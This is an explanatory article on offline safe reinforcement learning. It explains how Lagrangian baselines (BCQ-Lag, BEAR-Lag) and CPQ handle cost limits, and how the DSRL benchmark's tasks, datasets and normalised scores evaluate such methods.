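# Constraint violations and over-conservatism of offline Lagrangian methods: the benchmark evidence

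## Constrained learning from fixed data, and how BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag work

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a program, called the policy, to choose actions that earn a high total reward within a safety limit. "Offline" means that the training algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience and can't try anything new. "Safe" means only that the policy must keep a second running total, the cost, below a figure chosen in advance, where the cost is some measure of harm.

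Suppose a company wants to learn a driving policy from logs of thousands of trips. Some drivers in the logs were slow and careful, others were fast, and a few had collisions. The policy should make good progress while keeping collisions below an agreed rate, and the company can't train it by trial and error on public roads. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) motivates the problem with a similar example, a batch of driving data that includes some high-speed collisions. The field's main benchmark, described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), includes simulated driving tasks in which cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

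The simplest approach takes an offline method that already works for reward alone and adds a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost. Applying this to two well-known offline methods, BCQ and BEAR, gives BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Both are standard baselines, but Liu and colleagues found that methods of this type were sometimes too risky and sometimes too cautious.

### The constrained problem

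Researchers usually write the task as a constrained Markov decision process. It has states s (for a car, its position, speed and surrounding traffic) and actions a (steering, acceleration). The starting state is drawn from a distribution, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward r and a nonnegative cost c. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

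One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record is a trajectory τ. Adding up the steps gives two totals, the reward return and the cost return:

R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T  and  C(τ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

Write R(π) and C(π) for the averages of these totals over all the trajectories that the policy π might produce. The problem is then

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

where κ is the cost limit, the largest expected total cost per episode that a policy may incur.

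The limit applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. With κ = 10, a policy whose cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. Xu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any single step.

Liu and colleagues define the totals as plain sums over an episode, while Xu and colleagues use discounted sums, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ a little below 1. A cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000 as a plain sum, but to only about 100 with γ = 0.99. Learned value estimates are nearly always discounted, so code that compares one with κ has to put the two on the same scale first.

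### A price on cost

A limit is awkward to train against directly. The usual way round is to fold it into the objective as a penalty, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of points of reward that one unit of cost takes away. For example, a risky overtaking manoeuvre might earn 3 extra points for progress and add 1 unit of expected cost. It is worth doing at λ = 2, where it nets 1 point, but not at λ = 4, where it loses 1 point. Nobody knows the right value of λ beforehand, so the algorithm finds it by alternating between two steps.

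1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward.
2. Measure how far the policy's cost is from the limit and move the price by that amount: λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − κ)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the cost limit κ is 10 and the step size η is 0.01. If the policy's cost is 25 per episode, λ rises by 0.15. If the cost is 4, λ falls by 0.06, though never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost. λ stops changing when the cost equals the limit, or when λ has reached zero and the cost stays below the limit.

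OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a safe reinforcement learning library, gives the same update and warns that a large starting λ or a large step size can leave the policy with low reward, while small ones can leave it violating the constraint. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use a single λ for the whole problem, so a unit of cost carries the same penalty in every state. Some recent methods, including the one in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replace the single λ with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state.

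Recent offline work still uses this alternation. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) writes the task as a minimax problem and solves it by combining offline reinforcement learning with online optimisation. "Online" here means adjusting a quantity round by round, not running the policy.

### The dual problem and the duality gap

For any fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. A policy within the limit has C(π) − κ ≤ 0, so the penalty term never lowers its Lagrangian value below its reward. This makes d(λ) an upper bound on the reward that any policy can achieve within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the highest reward that any allowed policy achieves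 within the limit.

A duality gap can arise in a toy case with only two driving policies. The slow policy has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, the fast one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, and the cost limit is 10. Only the slow policy meets the limit, so the best safe reward is 4. In the dual problem, the Lagrangian is 4 + 10λ for the slow policy and 10 − 10λ for the fast one. The larger of the two is smallest where they cross, at λ = 0.3, and its value there is 7. The duality gap is 7 − 4 = 3.

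A third option is to toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive fast or slow. The average reward is then 7 and the average cost is 10, just inside the limit, and the duality gap disappears. Only the set of allowed policies changed, so the gap depends on the problem and the allowed policies, not on any particular training run. Even when the duality gap is zero, a trained policy can fall well short of the best safe one, for example because its cost estimates were wrong.

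### Why fixed data makes this harder

The second step of the alternation needs C(π), the current policy's cost. Online, it is easy to measure by running the policy and adding up the cost. *RBGA* (2026), which trains controllers for dexterous robot manipulation, does this in its online phase. After each round of data collection that completes any episodes, it updates λ by comparing their mean cost with a limit of 30. FSRL, the library that Liu and colleagues used to train the policies behind their datasets, also updates λ from the cost recorded in training episodes. Liu and colleagues note that even in the versions built on DDPG and SAC, two standard methods that learn their values from old data, the multiplier is still updated from the current policy's own behaviour.

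Offline there is nothing to count. The dataset records what other policies did and what it cost them, and the policy in training has never driven a metre. Its cost has to come from a prediction, and the thing that makes the prediction is a cost critic: a neural network Qc(s, a) that estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Xu and colleagues train it in the same way as the reward critic Qr. Take a recorded step, consisting of a state s, an action a, a cost c and a next state s′. Draw an action a′ from the current policy at s′. Then move the estimate towards

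Qc(s, a) ← c + γ Qc(s′, a′)

The recorded step supplies c and s′, but a′ comes from the new policy, and the dataset may contain nothing like it for that state. For example, the logs may contain no one overtaking on a blind bend. The network still returns a number for this out-of-distribution action, extrapolated from other roads and manoeuvres, and that number becomes part of the target for the step before, then for the step before that. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows how these errors build up. The error in one round of updates can be as large as the new error plus γ times the worst error inherited from the round before.

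Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated the effect for rewards. They trained two DDPG agents on a simulated hopping robot for a million steps, using an identical stream of data. One agent collected the data and the other only learned from it. The second agent did far worse in every trial. When the collecting agent overrated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result and corrected its estimate. The other agent could not test its estimates this way, and neither can any agent trained on a fixed dataset. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained SAC on expert data for a simulated running robot. Returns were negative although the value estimates were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap.

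A policy that maximises reward minus λ times predicted cost tends to favour actions whose reward is overestimated and actions whose cost is *under*estimated. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an example from a SAC baseline with a multiplier. Without a floor at zero, the cost critic's estimate fell to about −800, although the true value could only lie between 0 and 100, and the run's return collapsed. This was an online experiment, so the agent was still collecting new data. In their own offline method, Xu and colleagues train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, a common guard against optimism. They don't do the same for cost, where the lower estimate is the optimistic one.

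A cost limit also makes small errors matter more. A reward critic that is too high by 5 everywhere still ranks actions the same way, so the policy hardly changes, but a cost critic that is off by 5 everywhere can put a policy's estimated cost on the wrong side of the limit. The error then affects both alternating steps, the policy update through its cost penalty and the update of λ. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 25 and the critic's estimate is 8, λ falls when it should rise, and it can keep falling until the penalty is close to zero. If the true cost is 5 and the estimate is 14, λ rises for as long as the estimate stays there, and the policy gives up reward to fix a violation that does not exist. Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to these errors, with underestimated cost leading to risky policies and overestimated cost to overly conservative ones. The abstract of *Constraint-Conditioned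 Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, still lists both outcomes as consequences of out-of-distribution states and actions.

### BCQ

If the estimates are unreliable away from the data, an obvious remedy is to stay close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues built batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) on this idea. BCQ constructs an action in stages instead of using an ordinary policy network, which can output any action.

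BCQ first uses a generative model to propose n candidate actions. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress a recorded action, given its state, into a short random code and then rebuild the action from the code. After training, feeding in fresh random codes produces new actions that resemble the dataset's actions for that state.

A second network then adjusts each candidate slightly, by at most Φ in either direction. It is trained to make adjustments that raise the critic's estimate of future reward. This gives some variety around the recorded behaviour without a huge number of samples.

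Finally, the critic scores the adjusted candidates, and the policy takes the highest-scoring one. BCQ uses the same procedure to build the critic's training targets, so that the action a′ in the update also resembles the data. For these targets, it trains two critics and mixes their estimates with more weight on the lower one, which penalises states where the estimates differ.

The settings n and Φ control how much BCQ copies the dataset and how much it optimises. It purely imitates the dataset with one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning, with all the errors described above, when both are unlimited. Common values of Φ keep it close to imitation. The offline learning library d3rlpy, for example, defaults to 100 candidates and an adjustment of at most 0.05, on action scales that typically run from −1 to 1.

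In the original tests, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. In the later comparison by Kumar and colleagues, BCQ often performed about as well as plain imitation on data from a half-trained policy, and it did poorly on data from a random policy. They were presenting a competing method, but their reading that BCQ usually behaves like imitation fits its design, because it chooses among likely imitations of the actions in the data.

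### BEAR

Kumar and colleagues developed the competing method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), because they considered it unnecessarily strict to keep a policy close to the data's *distribution*. Suppose the logged drivers chose almost at random among five lanes. A policy that has to match their frequencies must also choose lanes almost at random, even if the data clearly show that one lane is best. For the critic, it matters whether the dataset contains an action at all. BEAR therefore aims to keep the policy within the *support* of the data, meaning the set of actions with a reasonable chance of appearing there, and leaves it free to favour any of them. Their error bound has one term that grows as the allowed policies stray from the data and another that grows as the set of allowed policies gets too small to contain a good one.

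BEAR has a normal policy network, and a limit on a statistical distance holds it near the data. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares two samples using a similarity function k. With x for actions from the data and y for actions from the policy,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

When the two samples look alike, the cross term cancels the other two and the distance is near zero. When the policy's actions lie far from the recorded ones, the cross term shrinks and the distance grows. In principle the formula compares whole distributions, but with only a few samples it mostly measures whether the two sets cover the same region, which is what BEAR needs. The paper supports this approximation with simulations, not a proof. Its best results used about four or five samples.

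In each update, BEAR trains several reward critics on the recorded steps. For a batch of states, it draws a few actions from the policy and a few that represent the data, and computes the MMD between them. It then changes the policy to raise the lowest of the critics' estimates while keeping the average MMD at or below a threshold ε, set to 0.05. This is also a constrained problem, which BEAR solves with its own multiplier, α. The policy maximises Qr − α (MMD − ε), and α rises when the policy is too far from the data and falls when it is close enough. To act, BEAR draws several actions from the policy and executes the one that the critic rates highest.

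BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin on the half-trained policy's data, and it also learned from random data. Kumar and colleagues note that performance sometimes decays in long training runs, and that methods restricting actions can be overly conservative, especially on data collected by a mixture of policies.

### What the cost critic and the multiplier change

Neither BCQ nor BEAR accounts for cost. Xu and colleagues describe a naïve way to add a cost constraint to each, and use the results as baselines called BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian. Both add the cost critic Qc, trained as above, and the multiplier λ. The policy must now maximise reward while keeping predicted cost at or below the limit and staying close enough to the data. OSRL, the code library that accompanies the benchmark, implements both methods in the same way, except that λ also responds to the accumulated excess cost and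 to how fast the excess is changing (a PID update).

| Method | What keeps it near the data | What the policy maximises | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Candidates from a generative model, small adjustments | Qr | None |
| BCQ-Lag | As in BCQ | Qr − λQc | λ |
| BEAR | Limit on MMD | Qr − α (MMD − ε) | α |
| BEAR-Lag | As in BEAR | Qr − λQc − α (MMD − ε) | λ and α |

Both algorithms adjust λ using a predicted cost. In Xu and colleagues' formulation, the algorithm averages Qc over states drawn from the dataset, with actions drawn from the policy, and compares the average with the limit. Even with a perfect critic, this is not quite the condition in the original problem, which limits the cost of a whole episode from its starting state. Dataset states come from all points of an episode, and a state near the end has little cost left to come. They were also generated by the old policies,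 and the new policy may visit different states.

BCQ-Lag mainly changes the network that adjusts the candidates, which now learns to lower predicted cost as well as raise predicted reward. The generative model is unchanged, so it still learns from the entire dataset, including the reckless drivers, and proposes their actions about as often as they occur. The cost penalty can affect only the small adjustment made afterwards and perhaps the choice among candidates. If most proposals at a junction are unsafe, an adjustment of 0.05 will not help much, whatever the value of λ.

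The cost multiplier λ can change the policy more in BEAR-Lag than in BCQ-Lag, since BEAR-Lag's policy network can in principle put all its weight on the safe actions in the data. But BEAR-Lag must also set a second multiplier, α, which keeps the policy close to the data. Xu and colleagues argue that staying close to the data and meeting the cost limit may not be compatible. If the data mix safe and unsafe driving, a policy that matches them will include some of the unsafe driving and may break the limit. Removing the unsafe trips first would reconcile the two conditions, but it would also discard high-reward driving that a better policy could have used. Their argument is strongest against distances that compare how often actions occur, and BEAR chose its distance to avoid matching those frequencies. How far BEAR-Lag avoids the conflict therefore depends on how well a few sampled actions represent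 the support of the data. Where the conflict remains, λ and α both keep rising, and reward counts for less and less in the policy's objective.

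## The first comparison: three simulated robots in 2021

Xu and colleagues tested BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag in 2021 as baselines for their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ). Their experiments give some early evidence of how much the conflict between staying near the data and keeping cost low matters in practice.

### The robots and the data

The three robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, are standard test cases from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, and the other two have two each. At every step the policy sets the torque at each joint, and it earns reward mainly by moving forward. The cost of a step is the amount of torque applied, on the reasoning that gentler use makes motors last longer. The discounted total cost must not exceed 30. With γ = 0.99, a steady 0.3 units of torque per step would add up to exactly 30.

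Torque is an easy cost to predict because it depends directly on the action, so every recorded step provides information about it. In a navigation task, by contrast, most steps may have zero cost, and the cost critic has to learn from occasional collisions. Rare or hidden costs therefore don't explain any difficulty the Lagrangian methods had on these robots.

Each dataset contains two million samples, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. Xu and colleagues trained the safe policy with CPO, an online method for constrained problems, using the same limit of 30. They trained the unsafe policy with PPO, a standard online method, until its returns levelled off at a high value. The mixture is meant to resemble data from an operator who usually acts safely but sometimes takes risks for extra benefit, although half is a large unsafe share for such an operator.

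Every method was trained for 500,000 steps and tested on ten episodes every 5,000 steps. Besides BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, the comparison included CBPL, an older offline method, and BC-Safe, which simply imitates the safe half of the data. Comparing a method with BC-Safe shows whether it has learned anything beyond copying. BC-Safe is a fairly demanding baseline here because CPO had already been trained to maximize reward within the limit. To beat BC-Safe, a method has to find reward that CPO missed, probably by using the unsafe half of the data.

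### Do the two constraints conflict?

Written out, the two conditions that the baselines have to satisfy are:

average Qc ≤ κ  and  D(π, data) ≤ ξ

Here D is some measure of distance between the policy and the data, and ξ is the largest distance allowed.

Suppose a robot makes one choice per episode, between a gentle gait with a cost of 20 and a forceful gait with a cost of 80. The data contain equal numbers of each, so a policy that copies the data has an average cost of 50. To meet an average cost limit of 30, a policy can use the forceful gait at most one time in six. A policy that uses it exactly that often is about 0.24 away from the data by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the policy must stay within a distance ξ of 0.1, it cannot also meet the cost limit, but if ξ is 0.3, some policies can do both. So even for a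 distance that compares frequencies, the conflict depends on how tightly the designer sets ξ.

Deleting the forceful episodes would rule out a gait that the constraint allows one time in six. Xu and colleagues therefore want a method that can "stitch" together parts of safe and unsafe trajectories, for example a forceful push-off followed by gentle running.

The conflict in this example disappears under a support constraint of the kind that Kumar and colleagues aimed for. Both gaits have a probability of one half in the data, so the policy may use either one at any frequency, including zero. Kumar and colleagues also tested frequency matching by replacing BEAR's distance with the KL divergence. This version did well on data from an optimal policy but worse than normal BEAR on data from a half-trained policy, even after they tuned it by hand.

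BEAR only approximates a support constraint, however, and the approximation can bring the conflict back. Say it samples four actions from the data, two gentle and two forceful, and four from a policy that is always gentle. Let the similarity k be 1 for two actions of the same type and 0.5 otherwise. The formula for the maximum mean discrepancy then gives

MMD² = 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 0.25

so the distance is 0.5, ten times BEAR's usual threshold of 0.05. Every action of the gentle policy is in the data, and a true support constraint would have no objection to it. The MMD is symmetric, so it penalises a policy for leaving out part of the data as well as for going beyond it. Kumar and colleagues suggest asymmetric measures as a possible improvement.

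Averaging Qc over the dataset's *states* can also overestimate the new policy's cost, since half of them come from the unsafe policy. For states where a robot is running at full speed, the data may contain only forceful actions. Suppose the predicted future cost is 80 in such states and 20 in the others. The average is 50, so λ rises, even if the new policy would start gently, never reach the fast states and incur a cost of only 20. Better control of the policy's actions would not remove the fast states from the average.

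### What happened in training

Xu and colleagues report that CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while staying within the limit. BCQ-Lag did better than BEAR-Lag, but its learning curves zigzagged. CBPL diverged on all three robots.

Xu and colleagues trace BEAR-Lag's poor results to its two multipliers, λ for cost and α for distance from the data, which rose alternately. When cost is too high, λ rises and pushes the policy towards gentle actions. That takes the policy away from half of the data, so α rises and pulls it back towards the mixture, which raises the cost again. If no policy satisfies both conditions, this can continue indefinitely. Meanwhile the weight on reward stays at 1, and Xu and colleagues describe the reward critic's effect as diluted. If the three terms are on similar scales, reward makes up a third of the total weight when both multipliers are 1, but less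 than 5% when both are 10.

More constraints could make this worse. *CORMA* (2026), which proposes a method for several cost limits at once, still uses BEAR-Lag as a baseline and gives it a separate multiplier for each limit. With three cost limits, BEAR-Lag would have four multipliers, counting α.

The explanation is less convincing for BCQ-Lag. Xu and colleagues attribute its zigzags to a "similar reason", but BCQ-Lag has no α to compete with λ. A single multiplier can also oscillate on its own if it responds too late or too strongly to changes in cost.

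The ranking of the two baselines also fits poorly with the argument about copying. Kumar and colleagues say BCQ implicitly matches the action frequencies in the data, and they designed BEAR not to. If copying unsafe actions were the main problem, BCQ-Lag should have done worse than BEAR-Lag, but it did better. This result is more consistent with a problem caused by BEAR-Lag's two competing multipliers than with one caused by frequency matching, though BCQ and BEAR differ in too many other ways to be sure. Running BEAR-Lag with α held fixed would test this more directly.

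Xu and colleagues call the combined approach too conservative, but by their argument it could also be unsafe. If the data constraint dominates, the policy copies unsafe actions and exceeds the cost limit. If the cost limit dominates, the policy may give up reward that it could have earned safely. Their argument gives a reason to expect a bad compromise, but not to expect one of these failures over the other.

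CBPL failed for a different reason. Le, Voloshin and Yue introduced it in 2019 for problems with discrete actions, and Xu and colleagues adapted it to continuous torques. It estimates a policy's cost by fitted Q evaluation, which repeatedly fits a model to the recorded cost plus the model's own prediction for the next step. CBPL relies on the data covering the possible actions well, and it has nothing like BCQ's generative model or BEAR's distance limit to keep the policy near the recorded actions. Xu and colleagues attribute its divergence to large errors on out-of-distribution actions. The baselines that stayed near the data did not diverge.

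The researchers who ran all of these baselines were proposing a rival method, CPQ, and had more reason to tune it than BEAR-Lag. The step sizes of λ and α, for instance, could affect how badly the two multipliers interfere. The comparison also covers only three similar robots and one way of mixing data. It shows that BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag can fail in the ways described, but not how often they do.

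### How CPQ works

CPQ has no explicit limit on the policy's distance from the data. Instead, it treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe.

It starts by training a conditional variational autoencoder, the same type of generative model that BCQ uses, but CPQ uses it to detect unusual actions. The model compresses each action into a distribution over short codes. If that distribution is too far from the standard one, CPQ flags the action as out-of-distribution. It then trains the cost critic to minimise

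average (Qc(s, a) − target)² − w × average Qc(s, ã)

where ã stands for the flagged actions among those sampled from the policy. The first term fits the recorded costs as usual, and the second pushes up the predicted cost of flagged actions. The weight w adjusts automatically and stops rising once their average prediction exceeds 1.5 times the limit, or 45 in these experiments.

The obvious next step would be to use this cost critic with a Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues tried that first and found that it did not work well, because the inflated costs spread to ordinary actions near the edge of the data. CPQ therefore drops λ and changes the reward critic's update:

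Qr(s, a) ← r + γ × 1[Qc(s′, a′) ≤ κ] × Qr(s′, a′)

The bracketed term is 1 if the next action's predicted cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limit is 30, and a leap leads to a state where the policy's next action has a predicted future reward of 200 but a predicted cost of 35. The leap is then credited only with its immediate reward, not with any of the 200. Zero is a pessimistic value because the method assumes rewards are never negative. The policy then maximises Qr, with the same test applied to its own actions.

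Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough w puts the predicted cost of all out-of-distribution actions above the limit, and that the final policy's *predicted* cost is within the limit. In their idealised analysis, the prediction is never lower than the true cost, so the true cost is within the limit too. But a neural network can underestimate cost even on familiar actions, and then the true cost can exceed the limit. Their bound on lost reward is also very loose because it includes a factor of 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is nearly 4 million at γ = 0.99.

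CPQ sometimes kept costs further below the limit than necessary. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the detector mistakenly flagging ordinary actions, which made their estimated costs too high. In a separate test, they found that CPQ still performed well when the cost limit changed.

### CPQ on the later benchmark

Xu and colleagues published CPQ at the AAAI conference in June 2022. A year later, Liu and colleagues included it in tests on DSRL, their collection of 38 datasets. Their scores are normalised so that a cost above 1 exceeds the limit, and rewards of 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest recorded for the task. The table compares CPQ with BC-Safe, using results from the journal version of their paper. The last three rows show the robots from the 2021 experiments, now with a limit on speed instead of torque.

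| Tasks | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21 robot tasks, average) | 0.27 | 2.79 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 robot tasks, average) | 0.33 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks, average) | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.14 | 2.11 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
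| Walker2d, speed limit | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

CPQ had beaten BC-Safe in 2021, but here BC-Safe earned more reward in every row and stayed within the cost limit. CPQ's average cost was within the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks, and on 14 of those its reward was 0.04 or less. Its cost reached 12.51 times the limit on a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons.

Many things had changed besides the definition of cost. The DSRL data came from many policies trained under different cost limits, instead of one safe policy and one unsafe one. Liu and colleagues used their own implementation of CPQ, trained it for 100,000 to 200,000 steps instead of 500,000, and averaged the results over three cost limits. They were also not entirely neutral, since the comparison included CDT, a method that several of them had developed. The later results do not show that the 2021 results were mistaken,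 only that they did not carry over to new conditions, even on the same robots.

CPQ's all-or-nothing test may explain why it was too conservative on some tasks and exceeded the cost limit on others. If the cost critic overestimates so much that every action appears to exceed the limit, all the bracketed terms become 0 and the policy's objective no longer distinguishes between actions. That would fit the driving results, where CPQ incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. If the critic underestimates so much that every action appears to be within the limit, the terms are all 1 and CPQ maximizes reward with no penalty, which would fit the button tasks. Liu and colleagues also blame inaccurate cost estimates for CPQ's failures. CPQ is still used as a baseline, and *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) retrained it for a comparison on fifteen of the DSRL tasks.

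## How the DSRL benchmark tests a method

DSRL is much broader than the 2021 comparison. It has 38 tasks, each with its own dataset, and Liu and colleagues ran seven methods on every task.

### The tasks

The tasks come from three simulation suites, and the datasets hold just over 75,000 trajectories in total.

| Suite | Tasks | What the policy does | Steps per episode | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
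| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | Reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or circles, while avoiding hazards | 500 or 1,000 | 40,310 |
| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | Runs or swims forward under a speed limit | 1,000 | 11,399 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | Runs or circles within boundaries | 100 to 500 | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | Drives a car in traffic | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The 16 navigation tasks combine four activities (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) with two robots (Point and Car) and two levels of difficulty. BulletSafetyGym has two activities (Run and Circle) and four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a legged "ant"). The nine driving tasks combine three kinds of road with three densities of traffic.

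In many of the tasks, reward and cost conflict directly. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the Circle task in BulletSafetyGym, where the robot earns reward for running round a circle, but the safe region is smaller than the circle, so the most rewarding path leaves the safe region. In the paper's version of these tasks, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and the total cost is the number of steps in violation. How strict a given limit is therefore depends on the length of the episode. A limit of 10 allows violations in 10% of the steps in BallRun, which lasts 100 steps, but in only 2% of the steps in AntCircle, which lasts 500.

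### How the data were made

To produce the data, Liu and colleagues trained online safe-learning algorithms in the simulators and recorded the resulting behaviour. They chose from seven algorithms, four of which use a Lagrange multiplier. During training they gradually raised or lowered the cost limit so that the same algorithm produced both cautious and risky behaviour. They also kept the policies' actions fairly random, because a policy whose actions become fixed too early can't adapt when the limit changes. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver.

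This is a more helpful dataset than most companies would have. Much of it comes from policies that were learning to respect a limit, so it probably contains safe, competent behaviour for many of the limits tested. An offline method still has to pick that behaviour out from the rest.

The researchers then merged the recordings and thinned them out. The CDT paper describes a simple version of this step, which divides total cost and total reward into a grid, keeps a fixed number of random trajectories from each cell, and discards the rest. If one cell contains 900 trajectories and another contains 10, keeping 10 from each changes their ratio from 90 to 1 to an even split.

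Two trajectories with similar totals count as near-duplicates here, even if the robot took quite different routes. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the discarded trajectories may not have been redundant.

Thinning also changes how often each kind of behaviour appears, which affects any method that copies the data. If reckless trajectories were rare in the original recordings, thinning makes them relatively more common, and a policy that imitates the dataset becomes more reckless too. BCQ-Lag's generative model also imitates the dataset, so the method's cost on DSRL depends partly on how the researchers built the datasets.

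### The cost-reward plot

A cost-reward plot summarises a dataset by drawing one dot per trajectory, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. A vertical line at the cost limit κ separates the trajectories that meet the limit, on the left, from those that exceed it. The CDT paper defines two quantities that can be read off the plot:

PF(κ) = the highest R(τ) among trajectories with C(τ) ≤ κ

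IPF(κ) = the highest R(τ) among trajectories with C(τ) ≥ κ

If the best trajectory on the left has a reward of 60 and the best on the right has 90, the difference PF − IPF is −30. Liu and colleagues call trajectories with high reward and high cost "tempting", since a method that maximizes reward will tend to copy them. If the difference were positive, the most rewarding behaviour in the data would already be safe, and an ordinary offline method might do well without accounting for cost. The CDT paper conjectures that, within a single task, a lower difference makes the problem harder.

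The highest recorded reward tends to rise with cost in BulletSafetyGym, in the velocity tasks and in most of the driving tasks. The pattern is much less clear in Goal, Button and Push, where the layout changes at random from one episode to the next. Sometimes the robot starts with a clear path to its goal and collects a high reward at no cost. That episode appears as a dot at the top left of the plot, but no policy can count on getting such a layout. Because the cost limit applies to an average over episodes, the reward of the best dot within the limit can be higher than a safe policy could achieve on average.

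### The methods in the comparison

Besides BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ, the benchmark includes two imitation methods and two more elaborate methods. BC-All imitates the entire dataset without using reward, cost or the limit. BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories that meet the limit, so it needs a new training run whenever the limit changes.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states and actions, along with targets for the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. Users can change the limit after training by changing the cost target. COptiDICE (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often the best policy would visit each state and action compared with the dataset, and is designed to keep an upper estimate of the cost within the limit.

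Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that COptiDICE also has a Lagrange multiplier. Comparing it with BCQ-Lag therefore means comparing two Lagrangian methods that estimate cost differently. COptiDICE reweights the costs recorded in the data and has no cost critic of the usual kind. Kim and colleagues also note that earlier methods in COptiDICE's family had mostly worked on small, finite problems or had struggled with continuous states and actions, which all the DSRL tasks have.

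BC-All is a useful reference point for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag because it shows the constraint cost of copying the data. If a Lagrangian method's cost is as high as BC-All's, its multiplier has done little to reduce it.

BC-Safe serves the same purpose as in the 2021 comparison, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Small copying errors can take a policy into states that its training trajectories never visited, and under a tight limit there may be few safe trajectories to learn from. BC-Safe's average cost was 3.38 times the limit on CarCircle2 and 3.25 times the limit on one of the driving tasks.

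### The two scores

Let R_π and C_π be a policy's average total reward and total cost per episode, without discounting. Liu and colleagues rescale them as follows:

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C_π / κ

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task. If κ is zero, the cost formula adds a small constant to its numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The *DSRL* package stores r_min and r_max for each task, so filtering the data does not change them.

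A safe policy may be unable to reach a normalised reward of 1, because r_max can come from a trajectory that broke the limit. Suppose the recorded rewards run from 100 to 500 and the best possible safe policy earns 340. Its normalised reward is only 0.6, so a policy that earns 300 and scores 0.5 is quite good. A low normalised reward is therefore weak evidence of over-conservatism unless some other method earns more within the same limit. BC-Safe often provides that comparison.

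A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. The CDT paper ranks any safe policy above any unsafe one, then ranks safe policies by reward and unsafe ones by cost. Under this rule, a robot that stands still and incurs no cost beats one that does its task well but exceeds the limit by 1%. The ranking makes sense if the limit is a firm requirement, but a method can score well on safety by doing nothing useful. Readers therefore need both the reward and the cost to tell such a method from one that is safe and does its task.

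### Three limits, three seeds, twenty episodes

Liu and colleagues tested every method at three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. For each limit, they trained with three random seeds and ran each trained policy for 20 episodes, so each published score is an average over 180 episodes (3 limits × 3 seeds × 20 episodes). A method that must be retrained for each limit needs 342 training runs to cover the 38 tasks.

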